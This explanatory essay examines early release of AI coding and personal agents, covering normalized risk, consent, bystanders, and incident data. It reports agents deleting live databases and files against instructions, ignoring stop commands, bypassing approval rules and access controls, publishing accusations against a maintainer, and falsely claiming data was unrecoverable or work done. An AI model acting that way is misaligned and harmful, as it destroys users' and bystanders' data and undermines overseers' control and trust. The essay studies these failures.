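These experiments mostly concern individuals. Dillon notes that people's precautions depend partly on what their neighbors do, but considers the effect of near misses on group decisions an open question. For agents, one can at least trace how a habit could spread.

Shared settings are one way early use can make dangerous practice normal. Suppose a programmer tires of approving the same commands and adds them to a list that the agent may run without asking. If the team stores that list with the project's code, colleagues who download the project may get the permissions too, without anyone having to argue that the approval prompts are unnecessary. The first programmer may have watched those commands run safely a hundred times, but the newcomers would be relying on the list without that experience.

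Demonstrations can spread risky habits further. Someone recording a video of an agent has good reason to switch off the approval prompts, which slow it down, and to leave out failed attempts. Viewers see the agent work quickly and do no damage, so they get an even more favorable impression of it than they would from using it themselves.

Workplaces can then reward the habit. In the first study of *Bold or reckless?*, people compared employees who had taken a risk and succeeded with others who had avoided it. On a scale where 50% meant both employees were equally likely to have an outcome, they rated the successful risk-taker at 79% for being promoted and 27% for losing their job in a downsizing. If an agent seldom fails, nearly everyone who skips the checks will count as successful in a given year. Their managers see the extra output, but a careful colleague can't point to a disaster they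 prevented.

rob137, in *Today's Bite Point*, describes such a change from the inside. One spring, programmers considered it "slightly heretical" to run a coding agent without checking each action, and many of those who did so kept fairly quiet about it. It has since become standard, and rob137 knows people who now review a finished set of changes rather than each step. This is one programmer's impression, but it describes a norm changing in the open: people now admit to what they used to hide.

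It is hard to object to a change like this while it is happening. *Conditions, Not Causes* applies safety researcher Sidney Dekker's idea of "drift into failure" to a hypothetical team that uses an agent for eighteen months. Early results are good, confidence builds, and oversight loosens without any single decision to loosen it. With no such decision to challenge, a cautious team member may never find the right time to speak up.

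A product's default settings can finish making a risky practice normal. A person who starts using Claude Code in auto mode never forms the habit of approving each action, and may not know that other users once did. Longtime users can at least remember the old rule and ask why it was dropped, but newcomers have no sense that they are breaking one. Similarly, engineers who joined NASA late in the history of the O-ring problem would have found some erosion already listed as an accepted risk.

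### When dropping a rule is learning

Rob137 sees this history as progress. As models improved, their individual actions became so reliable that checking each one was no longer worth the effort, and people moved their checks to where they were more useful. "But what if the dangerous things become safe?" rob137 asks. This argument is the best reply to Rehberger, because a rule written for a weak tool should lapse when the tool gets better, and a team that keeps every old precaution has less attention for real dangers.

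The reply is correct whenever the tool really has become safe enough, but people who are drifting believe that too. A group that is learning and a group that is drifting both relax a rule, see good results and relax it further. The difference is whether the group dropped the rule because it measured the hazard and found it acceptably small, or only because nothing had gone wrong.

NASA's engineers failed this test even though they analyzed the damage. The commission found that neither NASA nor its contractor understood why the damage was happening. They also had not analyzed the flight history carefully, so when engineers warned about the cold on the eve of the launch, they lacked the data to assess the danger. When the damage exceeded the limit, NASA accepted more damage. A useful measurement has to be able to count against the practice, so people need to decide beforehand what result would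 make them restore the old rule.

The test can give different results for different hazards, even in a single setting. Suppose a programmer has closely watched an agent make 2,000 edits. If the agent edited the wrong file 1% of the time, the programmer would have seen about twenty such errors, so seeing none is a good reason to stop checking for them. But the same 2,000 edits are almost no evidence of how the agent would respond to hidden instructions. Rob137's confidence in individual actions may therefore be justified for everyday errors without being a reason to give an agent access to both strangers' emails and a company's payments.

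Auto mode and bypass mode both spare the user most prompts, but the reasons for trusting them are different. Anthropic published the share of Apollo Research's attacks that got past auto mode, so people can dispute whether it is low enough. A user who turns on bypass mode after a month without problems has no comparable evidence about rare failures.

Few users could collect that evidence alone. They would need tests by someone trying to make the agent fail and records from many people's sessions, and the companies that sell agents are usually best placed to provide both. But when a team switches off a prompt, it can write down what would make it switch the prompt back on. An unexpected deletion might be enough, even if somebody recovered the file.

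## The case that people are being tested without agreeing to it

Both positions so far judge early release by its results, namely whether failures lead to fixes and whether people drift into bad habits. A third position is that a test can be wrong even if it teaches a lot, because some of the people in it never agreed to take part. When Chris Boyd's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages, his wife and contacts helped reveal a fault in OpenClaw. Even if the software improved as a result, that would not mean anyone had the right to involve them.

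### What "unwitting" can mean

Early adopters may not know that a product is immature, may know but not understand what could go wrong, or may understand but have no real choice. Medical researchers divide consent in much the same way. *Read the Belmont Report*, the US health department's copy of a 1979 statement by a national commission, reports wide agreement that consent involves information, comprehension and voluntariness.

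A customer who believed ai.com's promise of a secure agent would have lacked information. A programmer who knows that agents are unreliable may expect bad edits but never have heard of prompt injection, and so not expect a web page to make the agent reveal a password. An employee whose manager expects the whole team to use an agent may understand these risks but feel unable to refuse. The commission saw pressure from people in authority as a threat to voluntary consent, though it admitted that no one can say exactly where persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

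Developers can't fully inform users either. In The Star, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says of agents, "We don't understand why they do what they do." Developers can warn users that unknown failures exist, but can't describe them.

Bystanders usually have not given informed consent. Someone who receives a message from an agent may not know that an agent wrote it, has had no warning of what the agent might do with a reply, and did not choose to be in its address book.

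### Society as a laboratory

The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) argue in *Society as a laboratory* that releasing a product can also be a way of testing it, though most companies would say they are only selling it. People tolerate mistakes in science because a laboratory keeps the consequences small. But scientists can't learn everything about a complicated technology in a laboratory, so its first real use also produces new knowledge, and the public bears the risk of mistakes. Krohn and Weyer call such releases "implicit experiments".

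One of Krohn and Weyer's cases is dioxin, a poison that formed as an unwanted by-product in some weedkillers. Workers at two manufacturers developed a skin disease in 1949. One of the companies, Boehringer, found a safer production method and informed all the other manufacturers by letter in 1957. Dow filed the letter and forgot it, production by the old method grew, and in 1962 the first customers reported the disease. Lawyers later accused Dow of doing no research on long-term exposure. Krohn and Weyer answer that "the exposure was the research process". What Boehringer had learned did not protect other companies' customers.

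A risky release counts as an experiment on their definition only if someone has hypotheses, a situation that can test them, a way of observing the effects, and an organized research process. Anthropic's research preview of auto mode seems to qualify, but an agent that a volunteer posts online probably doesn't if nobody collects reports of its failures. Not being an experiment hardly excuses such a release, since people run the same risks and nobody learns from them.

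Medical ethics doesn't settle whether agent users deserve the protections of research subjects. The Belmont Report defines research as activity meant to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge, and it says a treatment is not research just because it is new. The report calls for radically new procedures to enter formal research early, but it declines to make policy for social experiments because they might raise quite different problems. An engineering ethics textbook, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, argues by analogy that if society insists on strict controls for medical experiments, it should also insist on them for technologies that can affect people just as much.

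The protection people get depends on who is experimenting on them. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI bots on Reddit for months to see whether the bots could change people's opinions. According to *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025), the researchers did not tell the site or ask its users, and they changed the experiment without notifying their ethics board. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' tactics, lists Reddit users' objections, including the lack of consent and the bots' false identities. A company whose agent writes to the same people in ordinary business normally has no ethics board to notify, even though those people have not consented either.

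### Conditions for a responsible experiment

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little practical experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. A technology can be experimental in only some respects. Engineers have run nuclear power plants for decades, but nobody has stored nuclear waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, programmers have plenty of experience with agents that edit files, while consumers have very little with agents that handle their money.

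Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can be the main test for such technologies. Developers often can't identify everyone a technology might affect. Even if they could, requiring consent would give each person a veto over something that might benefit millions. The information a sensible person would want before consenting may also not exist yet.

He therefore worked out sixteen conditions for a new technology from the principles underlying the Nuremberg Code, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* and the US rules for research on human subjects. Several require developers to use other tests first, contain the risks, and scale up deliberately. The conditions replace each person's consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, van de Poel also wants subjects to have a say in the experiment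 and a way to leave it, with extra protection for vulnerable people.

| | Medical trial | Van de Poel's conditions | Typical agent release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Each participant agrees after learning the risks | Subjects know the risks, and a legitimate public body approves | Users accept terms or pass a warning; bystanders do neither |
| Leaving | Participants can withdraw | Subjects can withdraw | Users can uninstall the agent; bystanders have nothing to uninstall |
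| Stopping | Researchers end the trial if it proves too dangerous | Someone is able and willing to change or stop it | A company can change a model on its own servers; nobody can recall published code |
| Oversight | An ethics committee reviews the plan | A public body approves, and everyone's responsibilities are clear | The developer usually decides when the agent is ready |
| Harm | Participants receive treatment and compensation | Someone reverses the harm or compensates for it | Terms usually limit what the developer owes |

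OpenAI came fairly close to meeting several of these conditions when it tested its long-running model on its own staff and paused access after the model misbehaved. Meta's Muse drew half a million users in a week, which is hard to call deliberate scaling up, though Meta may have tested it privately first.

The conditions need not be equally strict for every agent. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) turns them into procedures for testing AI in schools. It recommends step-by-step testing for tools that leave the teacher in charge. Once teachers hand over some of the supervision, it would require such testing and would also require researchers to ask users about problems rather than wait for reports. By the same reasoning, an agent in auto-approve mode needs stricter testing than one that asks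 for approval before each command, because its user is less likely to catch a mistake.

These are still proposals. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, nobody has formally tested the social-experiment approach in an institution. Van de Poel himself treats the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and he accepts that other moral reasons can override them.

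Some philosophers doubt that it is useful to think of new technologies as social experiments. Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, criticizes three possible motivations for doing so. He had earlier objected that the approach would replace the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable, and van de Poel answered that objection in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). For agents, a new question may be an improvement, because "Are agents acceptable?" is too broad to answer. A developer can instead ask whether a particular agent, with a particular number of users, should be able to write to strangers yet.

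### Whether a warning amounts to consent

OpenClaw's developers tell anyone who reads its documentation and installation warning that the product is unfinished. The documentation calls OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment". The installation warning, which a user copied into *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*, describes a hobby project in beta that can read files, and adds that "a bad prompt can trick it into doing unsafe things". The warning also tells people who are not comfortable with basic security not to run the program.

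It is less clear whether users understand the danger. Steinberger blames the main security breaches on users who do not read the guidelines, according to The Star. In medical research, this would partly be the investigator's responsibility. Under the Belmont Report, investigators must make sure that subjects have understood the risks, and this duty grows as the risks become more serious. The report suggests that they might sometimes test subjects' comprehension, whereas software users can usually get past a warning by pressing a key.

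Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, asked ten people without technical backgrounds to run a security check and fix the weaknesses it found, using a tool the researchers had built. Afterwards, the participants' average rating of their own awareness of the risks fell from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, and they said they had discovered gaps in what they thought they knew. Six of the seven who understood the repair instructions completed the repairs, but none of the three who found them confusing did. The fall in awareness amounts to only two points across the whole group, and there was no control group, so the study can't show how common such confusion is. But it illustrates how a person could take a warning seriously and still be unable to act on it.

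The name of Claude Code's "dangerously skip permissions" option indicates a danger without specifying it. Anthropic's documentation adds that people should use the option only in isolated environments, such as virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. A programmer who turns it on inside a virtual machine has understood the warning, but one who turns it on where the agent can reach client records may have taken the name for a formality. Since both typed the same words, using the option is poor evidence of informed consent.

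A permission prompt is closer to real consent because it concerns one action. But Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and the record doesn't show whether a user thought about an approval or gave it by reflex.

Terms of service are even weaker evidence of consent. People have to accept them to use the product, often before they have seen what it does. Acceptance may show that a user agreed to a contract, but not that the user understood how the agent might fail. It also doesn't show that other people the agent might affect, such as the user's wife, agreed to anything.

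Better wording also can't give people a choice. A hobbyist can ignore OpenClaw, but an office worker whose employer has adopted an agent may not be able to. Employers can have administrators block risky settings such as bypass mode and auto mode in Claude Code. This protects workers from a colleague's choice of setting, but it doesn't let them refuse the agent.

### Who pays when an agent errs

When an agent fails, the user is often the first to lose work, money, or time spent cleaning up. Many people who run OpenClaw pay a model company by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. Zheng and colleagues describe an attack, demonstrated by other researchers, that made the agent use six to seven times as many tokens as normal. A victim would owe the model company for all of them, so the company could earn more from the failure than from normal use. Zheng and colleagues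 advise users to prepay a fixed sum instead of linking a credit card, so that a runaway agent stops when the balance reaches zero.

Developers also lose things, such as customers and engineers' time, but in return they gain knowledge they can use in later products. Users who keep using the agent share that benefit, but a bystander may get nothing.

Because some of the harm falls on other people, an agent can be worth using for a well-informed customer even when it does more harm than good overall. Suppose an agent saves its user $4 worth of time per session, but one session in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the user $2,000 and other people $3,000. After average losses of $2 per session, the user is still $2 ahead. Other people lose an average of $3, so everyone together is $1 worse off. Better warnings would not change the user's decision, because the user has already accounted for their own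 losses. The user would stop using the agent if they had to compensate the other people, or if the developer did so and raised the price to cover it.

### Which replies cover bystanders

Adults may take risks with their own property, which is a good defense of the hobbyist who reads OpenClaw's warning, buys a separate computer for the agent and gives it access to nothing important. Preventing that person from experimenting would show little respect for their judgment. But this principle does not cover risks to other people. In the Belmont Report, respecting autonomy means not obstructing people's actions "unless they are clearly detrimental to others".

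People learned most everyday technology by using it. Van de Poel expects surprises even after every reasonable effort to foresee them, and Krohn and Weyer consider real-life experiments unavoidable. They point out that air travel, though highly reliable, still improves partly through accidents. This reply partly applies to bystanders, since they too benefit from technologies that somebody had to try first. It justifies learning through use, but not any particular speed or scale. A developer who accepts it can still start with a small group and keep the agent away from strangers.

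As Steinberger's defense of OpenClaw implies, no one can withhold code that is already public. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) raises the more general difficulty that a new technology in society may have no outside experimenter who controls it. But before publishing, a developer still decides what the agent does by default. The agent could draft messages to other people and leave its owner to send them. Some users would change that setting and would then share responsibility for what their agents sent.

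A user who connects an agent to a family's messages is, in a sense, experimenting on the family. Van de Poel's condition about clear responsibilities therefore matters a lot for bystanders. Someone flooded with messages from a stranger's agent may not know whether to complain to its owner, the volunteers who wrote it or the company that runs the model.

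## Agent failures that users made public, and what changed afterwards

If early use makes agents safer, a public failure should lead to a fix, and similar failures should become rarer, even among people who use other products. If it mainly makes risky practice normal, people should keep using agents the same way and the same failures should recur. Three well-known cases are documented well enough to check, because the people affected described them in detail and the software makers replied.

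### Replit's deleted database

Replit is a platform where people build and run software by describing it to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin had been building this way for nine days. Lemkin is a technology investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

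Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order many times, including eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent had direct access to the live data, and when its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that wiped everything. Lemkin had not realized that Replit used a single database for testing and real customer data.

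The agent then told him that recovery was impossible. This was false, and he eventually got the data back, though SaaStr reports that the claim nearly prevented it. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that reverses database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Anyone who investigates a failure by asking the agent about it also risks getting a confident wrong answer.

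Lemkin posted about the incident on X as it unfolded, and outlets including Fortune (2025) covered it. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes. Replit would give each app separate databases for development and live data, and the agent could reach only the development database by default. It would also add one-click recovery, give the agent access to the documentation, and offer a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separate databases as already in beta. Lemkin kept using the product after what he called "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025).

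Separating the databases was a good fix because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions. However, SaaStr noted that Replit still could not enforce a freeze. The fix also may not have covered every existing app. Replit had said it would move existing apps to the new arrangement automatically, but its documentation still includes a guide for apps on an older database system, whose owners have to create the separate live database themselves.

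### The PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of the hosting company Railway. Anthropic does not run Cursor, so three companies besides PocketOS had a part in what happened.

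PocketOS's founder, Crane, published the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it searched for an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let anyone who held it delete live data.

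The volume turned out to hold the real customer records, and Railway's system deleted the backups along with it. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane had not approved the deletion, and his project's written rules required the agent to avoid destructive commands unless someone asked for them. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken. This list is weak evidence about the cause, though Crane treats it as a confession, because a language model can write a plausible explanation from the conversation whether or not the explanation is correct. The command that deleted the volume is better evidence, and Railway confirmed that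 its system received and executed it.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens already existed, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all of it.

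Railway also began delaying volume deletions made through its programming interface, which the agent had used, by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. These deletions had previously taken effect at once, while deletions through Railway's website already had the 48-hour delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, gives the agent's deletion as the reason. The fix came within a week and protects customers from mistaken deletions by any agent or by themselves.

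Railway had received a clear warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. On April 13, a customer trying to fix a failed database used the same command, chose the wrong volume and lost live data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether anything could be recovered and did not mention an AI agent. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the deletion delay applied only to the website. When Crane later reported the same behavior publicly, Railway's chief executive answered, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

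Someone at Railway already knew about the weakness, but the company treated it as a documented feature until Crane's post spread. A second loss within two weeks may have been enough to prompt the change, and Railway also argues that agents make the old design more dangerous because they do not hesitate as people do. Still, the size of Crane's audience probably mattered, since the forum post contained nearly everything an engineer would have needed to make the same fix.

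Cursor had warnings too. Crane mentions a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands, after which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. In the Cursor forum post *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, a user described an agent that had reset a local database without permission. Supporters of early release hope to learn from small failures like these. They showed that written instructions did not reliably stop the agent from doing damage, but they could not have shown that a token for managing domains could also delete a company's data.

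### OpenClaw

OpenClaw's failures are harder to follow from report to fix, because many kinds occurred at once and volunteers maintain the software. After OpenClaw became famous in late January 2026, security researchers found installations whose control panels were open to anyone on the internet. A stranger who found one might read the owner's messages or give the agent orders. Attackers also uploaded malicious add-ons to the project's public directory, including some that stole passwords. The project later began scanning add-ons for malware.

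Owners exposed themselves to these dangers by connecting the agent to the internet or installing the add-on, but most probably did not know it. An add-on can do its advertised job while copying the user's passwords, so users are unlikely to notice the theft during ordinary use. Specialists who searched for these problems did more to uncover them than early users who ran into them.

Ordinary users exposed the agent's mistakes. Chris Boyd, for example, publicized the flood of messages his agent had sent. His changes to his own copy of the code made him safer but did not, on their own, protect other users.

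In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how she had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent lost her instruction when it condensed the conversation to save space. It then began deleting emails in bulk and continued despite her repeated commands to stop, so she had to run to her computer to end it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also records the bulk deletion and the failed commands to stop.

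Supporters and critics of early release can both cite Yue's case. The failure depended on the size of her real inbox, so her test inbox could not have revealed it, and only real use did. But weeks of success on the test inbox had also persuaded her to trust the agent with her real email.

A single fix also protects OpenClaw's users less than Railway's 48-hour delay protected its customers. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis of 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, which found that the software's main weakness was that each layer applied its own trust checks, with no single policy covering the whole program. Fixing one layer leaves the others unchanged, which may partly explain why volunteers had so many advisories to handle.

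Ma and colleagues studied a larger group of users. They narrowed 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between January 31 and April 26, 2026, down to the 73,093 first-person posts cited earlier. They grouped the users' values into six broad kinds, such as dependability and affordability. Users who wrote about what the agent had delivered were mostly satisfied on five of the six, while those who wrote about supervising it were mostly dissatisfied on all six.

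The labels are only moderately reliable because the people who checked them could see the model's answers before giving their own. But the pattern is clear enough to help explain why people keep using agents that worry them. The agents do useful work, and the trouble comes mainly from having to watch them.

### Harm to people who never used the agent

The car rental companies and their customers had not chosen Cursor, and few of them could have known that an agent had access to their bookings. Something similar happened at Amazon in 2025 on a larger scale. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

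Amazon disputes that the AI was to blame and attributes the outage to access settings that a person had configured wrongly. The two explanations are easier to reconcile than they sound, because the agent needed those permissions to cause the outage, and a person who had them could have caused it too. Under either explanation, the obvious remedy is to give the agent its own narrower permissions. The customers who lost the service could do nothing about the problem, and to them the outage would have looked like any other.

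Wang and colleagues also describe an agent built on OpenClaw that submitted code to a volunteer project. After a maintainer rejected the code because an AI had written it, the agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The maintainer was a bystander, but he at least knew an agent was involved and could say so publicly.

### Whether the lesson spread

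PocketOS lost its database nine months after the Replit case made headlines, even though it had already taken the main precaution that Replit adopted. Its agent was working in a staging environment, separate from the live data, but a stray token gave it access to that data. The practice of separating the two environments had spread, but it was not enough. Fewer people had learned that a written instruction does not block an agent's actions. Crane drew that lesson after the deletion, arguing that the system receiving a command should enforce the limits.

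Other deletions had happened in the meantime. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files. The agent instead deleted the user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and lost a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs.

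The reports continued after Railway's fix. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports that a developer who wanted to clear clutter off a computer lost 700 gigabytes in August 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. The same outlet's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

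These later reports are weaker evidence than the Replit and PocketOS cases, in which the company confirmed what had happened. The loss of 48,000 files appears to rest on one person's Reddit post, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* uses the word "allegedly". The other three reports also each concern one person's own files, which outsiders can seldom check. The losses are still plausible, because an agent with permission to run shell commands can delete files in bulk.

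Nearly all of these people lost files on their own computers, where Railway's fix could not have helped them. A hosting company can delay every deletion on its servers, but on a laptop the agent usually deletes files directly, and Claude Code's rewind function does not cover files the agent deletes by shell command. To protect those users, someone would have to change the agent or the operating system, or persuade millions of people to keep backups. These cases suggest that a fix spreads well when one company controls the point that every dangerous command has to pass through, but slowly when each user or rival product has to apply it separately.

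The continuing reports also do not rule out that agents have become safer, since the number of people using them rose quickly over the same period. By JetBrains' count, the share of developers using Claude Code more than doubled between January and the middle of 2026. If the chance of a disaster in each session had stayed the same, the number of disasters would have roughly doubled too. The later deletions prove only that this kind of failure still happens.

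### What larger collections of failures show

Individual cases are weak evidence of which failures are common. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gathered 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about AI coding tools. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure during ordinary work, leaving 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical effect, and confirmed 547.

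In 221 of the 547 issues (40%), the agent had broken an explicit instruction or constraint. It had destroyed something without authorization in 134, got around access controls in 100, and claimed without evidence to have done something in 86. One issue could count in several categories. Lemkin's case, an extreme one, fits at least three of them.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures (60%) as high or critical in severity. Critical failures caused immediate and irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code, while high-severity failures were serious and took a lot of work to repair. The 60% figure can't be generalized to all agent failures, because people rarely file a public issue about a mistake they corrected in ten seconds.

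In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by starting from sessions rather than complaints. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public. A language model searched each log for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass removed claims the log did not support. This left 16,118 episodes. People checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

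In 90.5% of the episodes in this sample, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. The two studies define severity differently, but that alone can't explain the gap between 60% and less than 9%. Most of the gap probably comes from how each study found its failures.

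Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about 1 per 1,900 sessions. A programmer with 750 sessions a year, as in the earlier example, would have about a one in three chance of at least one such episode in a year. Some of the eleven were much milder than a deleted customer database. In one, an agent downgraded some important software packages. The estimate is also uncertain, because the language model matched the human experts' severity rating only 64% of the time. With so few severe cases, a handful of wrong labels could change the rate considerably.

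Tang and colleagues also found that the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and false reports by agents about their own work made up a growing share of episodes. That share can grow even if the number of such failures falls. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages while the share with a broken constraint rose from 30% to 45%, the number with a broken constraint would fall from 3 to 2.7 per hundred messages.

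The evidence is stronger for the increase in broken constraints than for the increase in false self-reports. Some developers use an agent inside a code editor, and others use it from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks. The rise in the share of broken constraints was statistically significant in both settings, but the rise in false self-reports was significant only when the researchers combined the data from both.

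The overall rate may have fallen because agents improved, but there are two other possible explanations. Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editors, and they became more common later in the period, which may explain some of the decline. The study also counts a failure only when the developer objects to it. Developers who no longer check what the agent does will object less often, so the measured rate could fall even if agents had not improved.

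Among the episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended only after the developer pushed back, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. These figures are only rough, because fewer than one episode in ten had a visible resolution and developers are more likely to mention a failure than a success. Even so, the low rate of lasting damage seems to depend partly on people paying attention.

Wang and colleagues took their cases from news reports instead. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records, and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its interactions with people. They identified 12 ways these interactions break down. In 261 incidents, for example, the agent went beyond what the user had asked for. They count chatbots and voice assistants as agents, and the user was involved at each step in 453 of the 695 incidents.

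All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both closely supervised systems and more independent ones, but with little supervision, people more often learned of an action after it was complete, as Lemkin did, or could not undo it. Designers can use this to ask what an agent's users will be able to see, stop and reverse. The findings do not show how often to expect each failure, and Wang and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions about frequency.

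### Why the counts are not rates

The number of public reports depends on three things:

$$R = N \times f \times r,$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions, $f$ is the number of harmful failures per session, and $r$ is the share of those failures that people report. Anyone outside the companies usually sees only $R$. Suppose that use doubles, agents become half as likely to fail, and growing public interest doubles the share of failures that people report. Reports then double, although each session is twice as safe.

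The 547 GitHub failures came from an unknown number of agent sessions. The 20,574 sessions are more informative because their total is known, but they come from developers who chose to publish their logs. Tang and colleagues warn that the sample leans toward early adopters and leaves out private projects and work inside companies. Agents are most likely to handle customer data in those settings.

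The databases miss some incidents that reach the news. Wang and colleagues compared entries with the word "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. The second database therefore included 30% of the first one's incidents. If it included 30% of all such incidents, its 16 entries would imply a total of roughly 53, of which the two databases together included 30. This estimate assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. Since both rely on news reports, they probably miss many of the same incidents, so the real total is likely to be higher.

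### Who never reports

The largest group of users who don't report failures may be those who don't know that anything went wrong. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an expensive database without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30. Users may never discover a leaked password, because it doesn't show up on a bill as most financial losses eventually do.

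In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to build a list of 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate work to them, then asked 73 experienced users about each one. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who had not, which suggests that public accounts could help others recognize a failure sooner.

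Fewer participants had encountered the exposure of sensitive information than any other type of failure. It could be rare or hard to detect, and a survey of users cannot show which. Mittal and colleagues also found that participants often did not remember the variety of failures they had encountered until they read a description of each. People will not report a failure they have forgotten, and most people who fixed one quickly will not report it either.

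Others notice a failure but have reasons to keep quiet. An employee may not be free to describe what happened inside a company, and a company has little to gain from telling customers that its agent deleted their records. A programmer who switched off the permission prompts may expect more ridicule than sympathy. TechRadar's summary under its story of the 48,000 files was "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", a crude way of saying the user had asked for it.

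Bystanders often cannot report what caused a failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from the company Lovable that wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. The fault went unnoticed and ended up in more than 170 apps. People whose data was in those apps could not inspect the code, and many may never have heard of Lovable.

Some users who speak up are also more likely to be heard than others. Lemkin is a well-known investor, Crane runs a company, and Yue does safety research at one of the largest AI developers. The customer who lost a database on April 13 had only a support forum. One employee replied there that the deletion was permanent, and Railway's software later marked the thread as solved.

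## Whether people take more risks when they feel protected

Replit's separate databases and Railway's 48-hour delay should both reduce the damage that agents do if customers keep using agents as before. But a customer who can cancel a deletion may supervise the agent less closely or give it more to do. Researchers call it risk compensation when people behave less cautiously because they feel better protected. It differs from the normalization of deviance, in which people relax only because nothing has gone wrong, without any new protection. Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from roads, where governments have counted deaths for decades.

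### Spending safety on speed

The economist Sam Peltzman explained risk compensation as a trade-off. Driving fast saves time and may be fun, but it raises the driver's chance of dying. In his model, a seat belt makes speed less dangerous, so drivers go faster, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that the model does not predict how much faster, so the extra speed could offset a little of the added safety or nearly all of it.

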